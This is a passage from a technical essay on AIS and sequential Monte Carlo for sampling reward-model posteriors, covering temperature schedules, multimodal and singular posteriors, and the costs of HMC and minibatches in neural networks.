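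| Temperatures needed | 1,000 parameters, 40,000 comparisons | 1,000 parameters, 400,000 comparisons | 4,000 parameters, 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS, equal spacing | 5 million | 50 million | 20 million |
| AIS, best spacing | 42,000 | 66,000 | 170,000 |
| SMC, best spacing | 206 | 257 | 412 |

With ten times as many comparisons, the equally spaced schedule needs ten times as many temperatures, but the best schedules need only 56% more for AIS and 25% more for SMC. The table shows only the number of temperatures, and each transition also takes longer with more data.

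AIS does badly if its schedule is too short. With 10,000 well-spaced temperatures, the log-weight variance would be 4.2 and the effective sample size about 1/70 of the number of runs. With the SMC sampler's 206 temperatures, the variance would be about 206, and no feasible number of runs would make up for it.

The advantage of SMC also depends on what one wants to estimate. A thousand AIS runs, each with 42,000 temperatures, together estimate the marginal likelihood with a relative variance of about 0.0017, using 42 million transitions. In an SMC sampler, the errors from all 206 stages accumulate in this estimate. By Syed and colleagues' formula, SMC would need about 206,000 particles to match the accuracy of AIS, and so the same 42 million transitions. SMC does need fewer transitions for posterior averages, such as the mean and variance of a reward gap, because their accuracy depends on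 the quality of the particles at the last temperature.

### Checking the calculation

Neal reached the same conclusion about dimension by a similar argument. With K independent and identically distributed components, the log-weight variance is proportional to K, so the best number of temperatures is also proportional to K. Neal contrasts this linear slowdown with simple importance sampling, whose efficiency falls exponentially with K.

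The formula for s can also be compared with Neal's six-parameter test, where the posterior mean was 1 instead of 0, which adds a term to v(β). With that term and Neal's actual schedule of 200 distributions, the formula gives a log-weight variance of about 0.45, assuming perfect transitions. The weights in Neal's runs imply a variance of about 0.75. Doubling the number of distributions reduced the observed variance to 0.38, compared with 0.23 from the formula. The formula gets the scaling with the number of distributions right but underestimates the variance by a factor of about 1.7, presumably because the Metropolis updates did not fully reach equilibrium.

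*On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (Le Fay, Chopin and Vihola, 2026) proves bounds for log-concave distributions without assuming perfect transitions. The log density of such a distribution curves downwards everywhere, so it has only one mode. Leaving aside how quickly the transitions mix, the number of Markov steps for a standard SMC sampler grows with √d for posterior averages and with d for the marginal likelihood. Both rates match the ideal calculation.

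Their schedule has the same form as the best Gaussian one. Its length in the example is roughly √d · log(1 + Λ)/c, which is about 3,100 temperatures with c at about 0.094. The schedule is meant to keep the effective sample size at or above half the number of particles after each step, and about 240 temperatures would be enough for that in the Gaussian example. The theorem therefore overestimates the number of temperatures needed by a factor of about 13, but its estimate scales correctly with dimension and the amount of data.

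The logarithm in this bound does not automatically carry over to Bradley-Terry. It requires the curvature of the loss to stay above a positive minimum, and the logistic loss approaches a straight line for large reward gaps. If the minimum curvature is zero, the length of Le Fay and colleagues' schedule is proportional to √d · Λ, which would be about 3.4 million temperatures here.

This is probably far too pessimistic. Suppose the loss grows linearly in every direction, as the summed logistic loss roughly does far from its minimum when no parameter setting fits all the labels. If we ignore the prior, the variance of the loss at β is then d/β², compared with d/(2β²) for a quadratic loss. The barrier over a given range of β is √2 times as large, but it still grows only with the logarithm of that range. This argument is rough, but an SMC sampler that measures its own effective sample size would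 take the longer steps wherever they were safe.

### The cost of real transitions

The transitions themselves also take more work as the dimension grows. For a log-concave posterior, Le Fay and colleagues use a known result that random-walk Metropolis needs a number of updates proportional to κd, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. Langevin methods, which use the gradient of the log posterior to choose their moves, can mix in a number of steps proportional to √d. With a combination of two such methods, Le Fay and colleagues obtain a total for the marginal likelihood of order

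d^(3/2) · κ^(7/2) / ε²,

where ε is the relative error and they leave out logarithmic factors. An increase in κ from 1 to 100 would multiply this bound by 10 million. Strongly correlated features would produce such an elongated posterior, and rescaling the parameters to even out the curvature would reduce κ.

Posterior averages are cheaper, especially with waste-free SMC, a variant that keeps all the intermediate states of its Markov chains instead of only their endpoints. Le Fay and colleagues analyse a version that uses short chains until the last temperature and then runs long ones, with a cost proportional to

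√d + 1/ε²,

multiplied by the time the transitions take to mix. Tempering becomes a start-up cost that does not increase with the accuracy required. However, the early chains cannot be too short. In a two-dimensional Gaussian test with a fixed budget, moving computation to the last temperature reduced the error at first. When the earlier chains became shorter than their mixing time, the final chains started far from their target and the bias grew sharply.

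The guarantees for AIS itself are much weaker. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, derive a bound for estimating the normalising constant that grows with

d · M² · A² / ε⁴,

where M is the smoothness, or maximum curvature, of the negative log density, and A is the action, which measures how much the distribution moves along the path. In the Gaussian example M is about 10,000, so M² alone contributes a factor of 100 million. The bound is an upper limit and says little about typical performance, but nothing in it confirms that AIS with real transitions pays only a logarithmic price for more data. The evidence for that comes from the ideal calculation, from the SMC results and from small tests such as Neal's.

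Together, they support the premise that annealing from prior to posterior is computationally feasible for a linear reward head. If the posterior has one well-shaped mode and the temperatures are well spaced, concentration increases the number of temperatures only by logarithmic factors. Dimension and the computation needed to process the dataset matter more.

### Finding the schedule

In practice nobody knows v(β) in advance. *Optimization of Annealed Importance Sampling Hyperparameters* (Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2022) describes linear and geometric schedules as the popular choices. The Gaussian example shows the risk of a linear schedule. A purely geometric schedule has to start from some positive β, and if that value is too large, the first jump from the prior makes the weights too variable to be useful.

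An SMC sampler that searches for each new β as it goes can base its target on the conditional effective sample size:

N · (sum of W·g)² / (sum of W·g²).

Here W is a particle's current share of the total weight, and g is its likelihood raised to the power of the proposed increase in β. Unlike the ordinary effective sample size, this measures only how much the next step would degrade the sample. The search takes little compute because the sampler has already computed every particle's likelihood. With a target of half the particles, the first step in the Gaussian example would end at β ≈ 0.000004, equivalent to about a sixth of one comparison. The last step would add the equivalent of about 1,500 comparisons.

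Le Fay and colleagues endorse this kind of rule for SMC because the effective sample size estimates the divergence between successive distributions that their theorems require to be small. However, the rule makes the running time unpredictable, and stopping early gives no usable estimate for the posterior. It also needs the weights of all the particles before any of them can move to the next distribution, so it does not suit AIS runs that finish one at a time.

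Syed and colleagues' alternative is to tune the schedule in rounds:

1. Run the sampler with a fixed schedule, starting with a single step from β = 0 to β = 1.
2. Estimate the discrepancy of each step from the average weight increment and the average squared increment.
3. Add up the square roots of these discrepancies to estimate how much of the barrier B lies below each β, and fit a smooth increasing curve through the results.
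4. Divide the total barrier into equal parts and read off the corresponding values of β for the next round.
5. Increase both the number of temperatures and the number of runs by a factor of √2, and repeat.

Each round uses a schedule fixed before it began, so its estimate of the marginal likelihood is unbiased. The AIS version needs to store only one parameter setting and some running totals, however many runs there are. Reaching 42,000 temperatures would take about 31 rounds, but because each round takes twice as much computation as the one before, the last accounts for about half the total. The estimate of B also indicates whether the schedule is long enough. AIS needs roughly B² temperatures, and a run with far fewer will have unreliable weights.

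Both methods use the particles to measure the path, so neither can detect a region that all the particles have missed. Tuning can make such a miss more likely. When Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz tuned AIS to maximise the effective sample size, the particles typically ended up too close together.

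## Separated modes and the limits of the geometric path

The calculations for a Gaussian posterior cover only a single mode. If the posterior has several separated modes, each AIS run usually settles into one of them partway along the path and stays there. The estimates then depend on how the runs divide among the modes.

### Neal's test with two modes

Neal added a second mode to the six-parameter problem. The original mode, where every parameter has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, holds a third of the probability. The other two thirds are in a narrower mode, where every parameter has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.05, so the true mean of each parameter is −1/3. He kept the same starting distribution, 200 temperatures and Metropolis updates.

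Only 27 of the 1,000 runs ended in the narrow mode, although it holds most of the probability. An unweighted average of the endpoints would have been about 0.95. The weights corrected for this because runs in the narrow mode had, on average, about 77 times the weight of runs in the broad one. The weighted estimate was −0.363 with a standard error of 0.107, which is compatible with the true value. However, the variance of the normalised weights was 27.6, compared with 1.12 for the single mode, and the effective sample size fell from 472 to 35.

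Neal then tried two and four times as many temperatures. The weights of runs within the same mode became more even, but no more runs reached the narrow mode and the standard errors hardly changed. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction q of the runs ends in a mode that holds a share p of the posterior, and all runs in the same mode have equal weights. Then

1 + V = p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q),

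where V is the variance of the normalised weights. With p = 2/3 and q = 0.027, V is 15.6. Even an infinitely fine schedule would leave an effective sample size of about 60 from 1,000 runs, unless it also changed q.

With 100 runs, there is roughly a 7% chance that none finds the narrow mode. To show what would happen, Neal took the first 100 runs that had ended in the broad mode. They gave an estimate of 0.992 with a standard error of 0.017, which put it about 78 standard errors from the true value. The estimated normalising constant was 0.000228, with a standard error of 0.000020, and the true value was 0.000744. Missing most of the posterior made the result look more precise because the remaining runs gave similar results.

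### How the mass moves between modes

Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018), in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, give an approximate formula for the mass of a Gaussian mode at inverse temperature β. If the modes are well separated and we ignore the base density, the mass is proportional to

w^β · |Σ|^((1−β)/2),

where w is the mode's share of the posterior and |Σ| is the determinant of its covariance matrix. The square root of |Σ| is proportional to the mode's volume. At β = 1 only the share matters, and near β = 0 only the volume does.

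In Neal's example, with d parameters instead of six, the narrow mode has 2^(−d) times the volume of the broad one and twice its mass, so its peak is 2^(d+1) times as high. Tempering raises the ratio of the heights to the power β and widens both modes by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of their volumes unchanged. The ratio of narrow to broad mass is therefore

(2^(d+1))^β · 2^(−d) = 2^((d+1)β − d).

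For six parameters, this ratio rises from 1/64 near β = 0 to 2 at β = 1, and the modes have equal mass at β = 6/7. Including Neal's base density changes the early values slightly. The narrow mode's share is then between 2.0% and 2.5% for all β from 0.02 to 0.1, close to the 2.7% of runs that ended in that mode. The runs evidently split between the modes in about the right proportions for those temperatures, but could no longer cross when most of the mass moved to the narrow mode. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) calls this abrupt shift "mass teleportation".

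The problem gets exponentially worse with dimension. The table uses the formula without the base density and assumes that runs stop crossing at β = 0.1.

| Parameters | Narrow-to-broad mass ratio at β = 0.1 | Average number of runs per visit to the narrow mode | β at which the masses are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.857 |
| 20 | 0.000004 | 240,000 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.980 |

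In every row, the narrow mode holds two thirds of the posterior. If one mode is only 10% wider than the other in each of 512 directions, instead of twice as wide, its volume is still more than 10²¹ times as large. Directions in which the modes have the same width don't affect this ratio.

### Two explanations of the same comparisons

For a reward model, two modes could correspond to two explanations of why labellers chose as they did. If accurate answers in the dataset were usually also detailed, one family of parameter settings could reward accuracy and another could reward detail. Both would predict the observed choices well, but they would score a detailed, wrong answer differently.

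A linear head with a Gaussian prior cannot have separated modes, because its log posterior is concave. It would represent this ambiguity as one wide mode covering both explanations and every mixture of them. A reward model whose inner layers are also uncertain can have separated modes, but how isolated they are in real networks is an empirical question.

The two explanations can fit the data almost equally well. In Neal's example, the narrow peak is 128 times as high as the other, a difference of 4.85 in log posterior density. If the prior densities are equal and there are 40,000 comparisons, the average training loss differs by 0.00012 per comparison. This difference would be too small to notice on a loss curve, but it is enough to give the narrow mode two thirds of the posterior probability.

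Suppose the first parameter in Neal's example is the reward gap between two unfamiliar responses. The full posterior has a mean gap of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.95, and gives a 42% probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Runs that miss the narrow mode give a mean of 0.99, a standard deviation of about 0.1 and a probability of 73%. If we apply the variance penalty from Hahami and colleagues to the gap, with c = 1, the full posterior gives −0.78 and the runs that miss the mode give 0.99. Training a policy on the value from those runs would push it towards a response that is probably worse, and the penalty would do almost nothing to prevent this.

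### Theorems on the geometric path

Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves the parameters a small step along the gradient of the log density and adds Gaussian noise. In the tempered version, the target density also moves along the geometric path, which amounts to AIS with Langevin transitions and no weights. *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics* (Chehab, Korba and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how fast the tempered version converges.

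The upper bounds depend on the log-Sobolev constant C of each tempered distribution. For a fixed target, the KL divergence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t/C), so a large constant allows slow mixing. If the runs start from the base distribution at β = 0, the divergence from the final target at time t is at most

A(1 − β_t) + A ∫₀ᵗ β′_s exp(−2 ∫ₛᵗ α_v dv) ds,

where α_v is 1/C for the tempered distribution at time v, β′ is the speed of the schedule, and A grows linearly with dimension. The first term is the distance still to go along the path, and the second is the cost of moving while mixing is slow. The theorem assumes that the gradients of both log densities are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a limited rate, and that both densities fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian far from the centre. A discrete-time version needs sufficiently small steps and has an extra term for their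 error.

If both distributions are strongly log-concave, Chehab and colleagues find the schedule that minimises the bound. When the target's minimum curvature is at least half the base's, the best schedule uses no tempering. A posterior is usually much more sharply curved than its prior, so for a single mode this bound gives no reason to anneal for faster convergence, though AIS still needs the intermediate temperatures to keep its weights even.

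The bound is useful only if the log-Sobolev constants stay small along the path, and the next theorem shows that they may not. The base is a standard Gaussian in one dimension. The target is almost entirely a Gaussian centred on m, with m at least 10, plus a smoothed uniform distribution from −m to 2m with weight exp(−m²/4). Its log-Sobolev constant is at most 81m⁵. For β between 1/2 and 1, however, the constant of the tempered distribution is at least

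exp(m²(1 − β)/100) / (40,000m) − m².

This grows exponentially because the intermediate distributions on the path have two modes, although the base and target have one each. The constants are very loose, and at β = 1/2 the bound is vacuous until m is about 70.

Large constants allow slow convergence but don't prove it, since they describe the worst starting point. Chehab and colleagues therefore also study runs that start from the standard Gaussian base. Their two-mode target is an equal mixture of that same Gaussian and a copy centred on m, with m at least 11. For any sequence of temperatures, the total variation distance from the target is at least

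1/20 − 16 · exp(−m²/64) · T,

where T is the total Langevin time. Getting the distance to zero takes a time of at least 1.6 when m = 20, but more than 200 million when m = 40.

The problem here comes from the base distribution, which sits on one mode and suppresses the other, and not from volume, since both modes have the same width. The far mode becomes a separate peak only after β passes 1/2, and its mass is then only about exp(−m²/8) times that of the near mode, or four in a million for m = 10. A Gaussian prior on a reward model's parameters could similarly suppress an explanation that needs large parameter values.

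The last theorem concerns a target with one mode, an equal mixture of a Gaussian centred on m and the smoothed uniform distribution, with m at least 4. Plain Langevin dynamics samples this target reasonably well, since the target's log-Sobolev constant is at most 324m³. Tempered runs stay far from the target for a time exponential in m² unless β is very close to 1. The bound becomes trivial at β = 1, where the runs can converge to the target by ordinary Langevin dynamics.

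### Gradient flows and tempering

In *Properties and limitations of geometric tempering for gradient flow dynamics*, Crucinio and Pathiraja (2026) extend this analysis to methods that move probability by reweighting. They describe sampling as gradient descent on the KL divergence from the target. The Wasserstein flow moves probability through space, as Langevin dynamics does, while the Fisher-Rao flow keeps points fixed and changes the probability of each.

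The bound for the Wasserstein flow assumes that the base and target are both strongly log-concave with Lipschitz gradients. It is the usual exponential decay plus a term that disappears only without tempering. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that tempering slows the flow down. For the Fisher-Rao flow, an exact comparison shows that a tempered target never brings the distribution closer to the final target than an untempered one does. This result requires bounded second moments and a limit on how fast the log ratio of the two densities can grow.

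The Fisher-Rao result is less damaging to AIS than it sounds, because the ordinary Fisher-Rao flow already follows the geometric path, with β = 1 − exp(−t). Tempering it therefore means annealing twice. Crucinio and Pathiraja point this out themselves and suggest combining movement with reweighting. In their experiments on Chehab and colleagues' two-mode target, the combined flow converged in fewer iterations than the Wasserstein flow, with or without tempering. Tempering did not speed up either flow.

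### What carries over to AIS

AIS weights correct the bias of tempered Langevin runs, but they do not put more runs into a neglected mode. The lower bounds on tempered Langevin dynamics are therefore evidence that AIS can have high variance, but weak evidence on their own. A total variation distance of 1/20 guarantees only that the normalised weight variance is at least 0.01, and a variance of 0.01 would be harmless.

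The number of runs in each mode is more informative. If four runs in a million end in a mode that holds half the posterior probability, the formula for V gives about 60,000. A sample of a thousand runs would almost certainly miss that mode.

There are also favorable convergence results for AIS when its weights are used. In *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions*, Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) study a target with two modes separated by an energy barrier of height H, where energy is the negative log density. Plain Langevin dynamics can take time exponential in H to cross the barrier. They prove that, for a fixed accuracy, the total time for AIS grows only as H², even when the locations of the modes are unknown. Their proof is for a space that wraps around at the edges. In *Rapid convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions on ℝᵈ*, Son (2026) extends the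 result to ordinary unbounded space and any finite number of modes, provided the energy grows at least quadratically far from the origin.

Both proofs assume smooth energies with non-degenerate peaks and saddles. They also require every mode to keep at least a fixed share of the mass throughout the temperature range, and the hard cases violate this requirement. Modes with equally high peaks satisfy it, but a much narrower mode among them has little mass even at the target. Neal's narrow mode matters only because its peak is much higher. Its share at high temperatures is about 1/65 in six dimensions, but would be around 10⁻³⁰ with 100 parameters. Agarwal and colleagues also note that their constants depend on dimension in a way they do not make explicit.

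Weights are essential to these results. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that annealed Langevin dynamics without reweighting or resampling cannot easily adjust the mass of a mode at low temperatures, so it can converge exponentially slowly. The paper's polynomial bound is for a sequential Monte Carlo sampler.

### Better starting points and other paths

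*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), a review, describes annealing-based samplers as the state of the art for multimodal distributions, but adds that the choice of path has a decisive effect. The simplest change is to start from a better base. One could train several reward models from different initialisations, fit a Gaussian around each solution, and use the mixture as the base. If half of Neal's runs ended in each mode, the imbalance between modes would contribute only 0.11 to the weight variance, instead of 15.6. The mixture's proportions can be wrong, because the weights correct them, but a mode that none of the training runs found would still be very hard to reach.

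Another option is to keep the mass of each mode constant along the path. Tawn and colleagues do this with the density

π(θ)^β · π(μ)^(1−β),

where π is the target and μ is the peak of the mode to which θ belongs. For well-separated Gaussian modes, the second factor cancels the change in mass. Under further assumptions, they show that a version of their sampler mixes in a time proportional to d(log d)², whereas ordinary tempering can take a time exponential in d. *Optimal Temperature Spacing for Regionally Weight-preserving Tempering* (2018) adds that the gaps between inverse temperatures should shrink as 1/√d on such a path.

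The method needs the location of every mode, and the practical version also uses the covariance matrix at each one. A full covariance matrix for a million parameters would have 10¹² entries. Tawn and colleagues argue that nobody can expect to weigh modes that they cannot find. This is reasonable, but it means the path solves the weighting problem and another algorithm must find the modes. *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) has a similar requirement. It splits the target into overlapping components and anneals each one separately with fixed weights, starting from a mixture that already reflects the modes.

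### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs a Markov chain at every temperature simultaneously and occasionally proposes to swap the states of two neighbouring chains. If their states are θ and φ at inverse temperatures β and γ, the swap succeeds with probability

min(1, f_β(φ) f_γ(θ) / (f_β(θ) f_γ(φ))).

The method lets a state stuck in one mode return to a high temperature, cross to another mode and cool down again, which an AIS run cannot do. However, it has to store a set of parameters for every temperature and pass information between the chains, and its samples are not independent.

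Parallel tempering also suffers from the same shift in mass. Tawn and colleagues cite results that its mixing time can grow exponentially with dimension when the modes have different shapes. In *Accelerating Parallel Tempering* (2018), ordinary parallel tempering struggled to escape its initial mode even on a five-dimensional Gaussian mixture whose modes had equal mass but different widths. More computation helps parallel tempering in a way that more temperatures did not help Neal's runs, but both methods will fail if the modes differ enough in volume.

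### Learned transport and diffusion

A neural network can learn a map that carries samples from each distribution on the path to the next, instead of waiting for random moves to do so. *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* describes several such methods, some of which still use importance weights to correct the map's errors. Learning the map is difficult if the relative masses of the modes change with temperature, because the map must then move probability between modes. Training also requires samples from the modes, and the network's inputs and outputs have the same dimension as the parameter vector it transports.

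Guo and colleagues prove lower bounds on the action of the geometric path, their measure of how far the distribution has to move, and use these bounds to explain mass teleportation. They replace the path with one based on diffusion, which gradually adds noise to the target until it becomes a simple distribution and then reverses the process. Unlike tempering, adding noise does not favour wide modes. But the reverse process needs the gradient of the log density at each noise level, which must be estimated because it has no simple formula, unlike the gradients on the geometric path. Their experiments show an advantage over AIS on multimodal targets.

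In *Score-Based Diffusion meets Annealed Importance Sampling*, Doucet, Grathwohl and colleagues keep the geometric path and improve the weights. Standard AIS compares each run with a convenient reverse process, which adds variance. They train a network to approximate the best reverse process, the exact time reversal of the forward runs. On a 500-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians whose true log normalising constant was 0, Langevin AIS with 256 steps estimated −83.5 and the learned version estimated 1.0.

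All eight components had the same width, so this test did not include the volume problem. A better reverse process doesn't change where the runs end, so it cannot recover a mode the runs never visit. When Doucet and colleagues also trained the forward sampler, it sometimes dropped modes. In their other main test, they sampled the hidden variables of a small image model, and the learned weights improved the results but roughly doubled the running time.

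There is little evidence yet that any of these alternatives works on the parameters of a large neural network. A 500-dimensional target is about the size of the 512-parameter reward head, whose posterior has only one mode if the head is linear and has a Gaussian prior. A full reward model with 7 billion parameters is 14 million times larger.

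## Posteriors of neural networks

A linear reward head with a Gaussian prior has a posterior with one mode. If the network's inner layers are uncertain too, the posterior can have many identical modes, long curved valleys and points where no Gaussian approximation holds. Some of these features make the parameters hard to sample but don't change any reward.

### Copies of the same function

In a layer with 512 hidden units, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Each parameter setting therefore has up to 512! copies, about 10¹¹⁶⁶, that assign the same reward to every response.

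A sampler cannot visit every copy of a mode that relabelling the hidden units produces, but it does not need to. Cameron, Eggers and Kroon (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient Annealed Importance Sampling for Efficient Online Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, make this point about mixture models, where relabelling the components gives modes that all contain the same information. The copies do not harm AIS weights either. If the prior is symmetric in the hidden units, so is every tempered posterior, and a run's weight has the same distribution whichever copy the run ends in.

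The copies make averages of individual weights meaningless, so the averaging has to be over rewards. They also affect the estimate of the marginal likelihood if the runs start near a few trained networks instead of from the prior. If the runs cover only one of the 512! copies, the estimate of log p(D) is too low by about 2,686 nats, although the reward predictions can still be right.

### Valleys

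Suppose a tiny reward model computes r = a·b·x, where x is a feature, a is the weight into a hidden unit and b is the weight out of it. The output depends on the weights only through their product, so if fitting the data requires ab = 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 fits equally well. Similarly, in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

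A Gaussian cannot follow such a curve. A straight line that follows the valley's direction at a = b = 1 reaches a = 1.5, b = 0.5, where the product is 0.75. If the posterior standard deviation of the product is 0.01, that value is 25 standard deviations too low. The valley is also hard to sample, because a sampler needs steps short enough for its width and must take many of them to cover its length.

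Other valleys are flat only on the training data. If no comparison in the dataset separates accuracy from detail, the network can reward one more and the other less without increasing the training loss, but the rewards it assigns to new responses will change. This variation is the epistemic uncertainty that a sampler should capture.

| Feature of the posterior | Effect on the parameters | Effect on reward predictions |
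|---|---|---|
| Permuted copies | Many identical modes | None |
| Valley where every reward is the same | Wide, curved spread | None along the valley, but its volume affects how much weight its reward function gets |
| Valley flat only on the training comparisons | Wide, curved spread | Rewards of new responses vary along it |
| Modes with different reward functions | Separate clusters | Predictions depend on the mass of each mode |

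### Singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction, and singular otherwise. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem requires regularity, so its Gaussian limit does not apply to typical neural networks, which are singular. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the usual Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the posterior's peak, fails for the same reason.

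Sumio Watanabe developed the theory that replaces it. It measures how much of the prior lies close to the best fit. Let K(θ) be the expected loss per comparison at θ, minus the lowest value that any setting achieves. For small ε, the prior probability that K(θ) is below ε is proportional to

ε^λ · (−log ε)^(ν−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and ν is its multiplicity. In a regular model the region is a small ellipsoid, which gives λ = d/2 and ν = 1. In a singular model λ can be much smaller, because there is more volume near a valley of optimal settings than near a single optimal point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the optimal settings form a curve or surface.

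Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the expansion of the log marginal likelihood:

−log p(D) = L(θ₀) + λ log n − (ν − 1) log log n + a random term of constant order.

L is the summed training loss, as before, and θ₀ is any setting with the lowest expected loss. The λ log n term arises because the posterior concentrates in a smaller share of the prior volume as n grows. In a regular model, each parameter's posterior width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so this share shrinks as n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of n^(−d/2) is (d/2) log n.

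In the product model, if the true product is 1, the optimal settings form a smooth curve, with λ = 1/2 and ν = 1. If the true product is 0, they form a cross (a = 0 or b = 0), and λ is still 1/2 but ν = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = d/2 = 1. With 40,000 comparisons, the penalty is 10.6 nats under the regular formula, 5.3 for the curve and 2.9 for the cross. Watanabe also works through a neural network with three parameters, for which λ is 3/4 instead of the regular 3/2.

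The theorem requires a bounded parameter space and a smooth (analytic) loss, and the loss of a ReLU network is not analytic. It also requires a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, which holds if the model is regular or if it can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Watanabe notes that the bound generally fails for a model that is both singular and misspecified. A neural reward model trained on the choices of people who disagree may well be both.

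A high marginal likelihood is also a poor guide to which trained model will predict best. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe a broad prior whose good settings are easy to identify from the data. The marginal likelihood penalizes this prior heavily because the posterior is much more concentrated than the prior, but that posterior can still be better than one from a prior with a higher marginal likelihood. Using AIS to choose the prior for a neural reward model could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

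### What the learning coefficient means for annealing

Watanabe proves that when β is a constant divided by log n, the average loss under the tempered posterior exceeds L(θ₀) by about λ/β. For a regular model this is d/(2β), the same as in the Gaussian calculation. If the variance of the loss follows the same pattern, it is λ/β² instead of d/(2β²), and the number of temperatures an AIS run needs is proportional to λ instead of d/2. A network with 1,000 parameters but a λ of 50 would then need about 4,200 temperatures in the earlier example instead of 42,000. This estimate is only a heuristic, because it extends a theorem about the mean in one range of temperatures to the variance along the whole path. It also assumes perfect transitions, which are harder to approximate in a curved valley.

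The learning coefficient can be estimated from the annealing runs by taking the difference in average loss between two temperatures, with β of order 1/log n, and dividing it by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. Watanabe's criterion uses a single temperature, β = 1/log n (0.094 for 40,000 comparisons), where the average loss approximates −log p(D). This approximation is less precise than a full AIS estimate. Under the theorem, its random error can have a standard deviation of up to about 16 nats when λ = 50.

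Different regions of one network's parameter space can have different learning coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a single trained network, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) identifies the global coefficient with the smallest local one. Replacing n by the effective data size βn gives a rough rule for how two regions compete along the annealing path. A region's negative log mass is about

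βn · (average loss) + λ log(βn).

Suppose region A has a lower average loss than region B by 0.005 per comparison, but its λ is higher by 10. With 40,000 comparisons, A holds almost all the posterior mass at β = 1. The two regions have equal mass at β of about 0.5, and at β = 0.1 region B has about 10²⁷ times the mass of A. Runs that cannot cross between the regions after β = 0.1 would all end in B. This is the same failure as with Neal's narrow mode, except that here the volume that causes it comes from valleys as well as wide peaks.

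### Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to investigate how isolated the important regions of the posterior are in real networks. HMC treats the parameter setting as the position of a particle sliding over the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion for many small gradient steps, and accepts or rejects the endpoint to correct for the error introduced by the step size. With exact gradients from the whole dataset, this procedure leaves the posterior unchanged.

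Their main test used a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on 40,960 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each iteration took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step needed a full pass through the data. Three chains of 290 iterations took about 61 million passes, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. By comparison, developers usually train a reward model with one pass through its training data.

To check for mixing, they compared the variance over all three chains with the variance within each one. A ratio near 1 means one chain covers about the same range as all three. For the predicted class probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a dataset of film reviews. Most individual weights also had low ratios, but some had very large ones, so the chains had clearly not mixed in weight space. Permuted copies would help produce this pattern, since chains in different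 copies can have different weights but give the same predictions.

With the same total computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with varied predictions, which a single chain can travel through. This is encouraging for annealing, because runs that meet no high barriers need not separate into different regions early. But 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities had not mixed by this measure, and they acknowledge that all the chains could have missed a region holding most of the posterior mass.

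They also used the HMC samples to evaluate methods that need less computation. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is Langevin dynamics with gradients from small batches of data, and a deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. In the table, agreement is how often a method's top prediction matches HMC's, and total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

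| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Gaussian approximation (mean-field variational) | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

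HMC predicted best on ordinary test images but did no better than a single network on corrupted ones. This is a reason to question the fifth premise, that a reward model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable for the responses an optimised policy produces.

AIS could use HMC for its transitions, with much shorter trajectories, because the weights are valid even if the runs do not equilibrate. But even with only ten gradient steps at each of 42,000 temperatures, each run would need 420,000 passes through the data.

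Later work reduced the computation that sampling needs, mainly by changing where it starts. *Position* (2026), which argues for more use of sampling in Bayesian deep learning, notes that older samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability and that many needed the full dataset at each step. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes the current approach, which starts several chains from networks already optimised by ordinary training. It credits these "Bayesian deep ensembles" with state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates and develops a version that uses minibatches. Unlike AIS, this approach has no valid importance weights for determining how much each chain's region should count, because nobody knows the probability density with which training produces a given network.

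### What minibatches break

Ordinary training computes each gradient from a minibatch of perhaps a few hundred examples. Using minibatches in AIS causes two separate errors, one in the transitions and one in the importance weights.

For the transitions, consider Langevin dynamics on one parameter whose posterior has precision Λ. With step size ε, and gradient noise of variance G from the minibatches, the samples settle at a variance of

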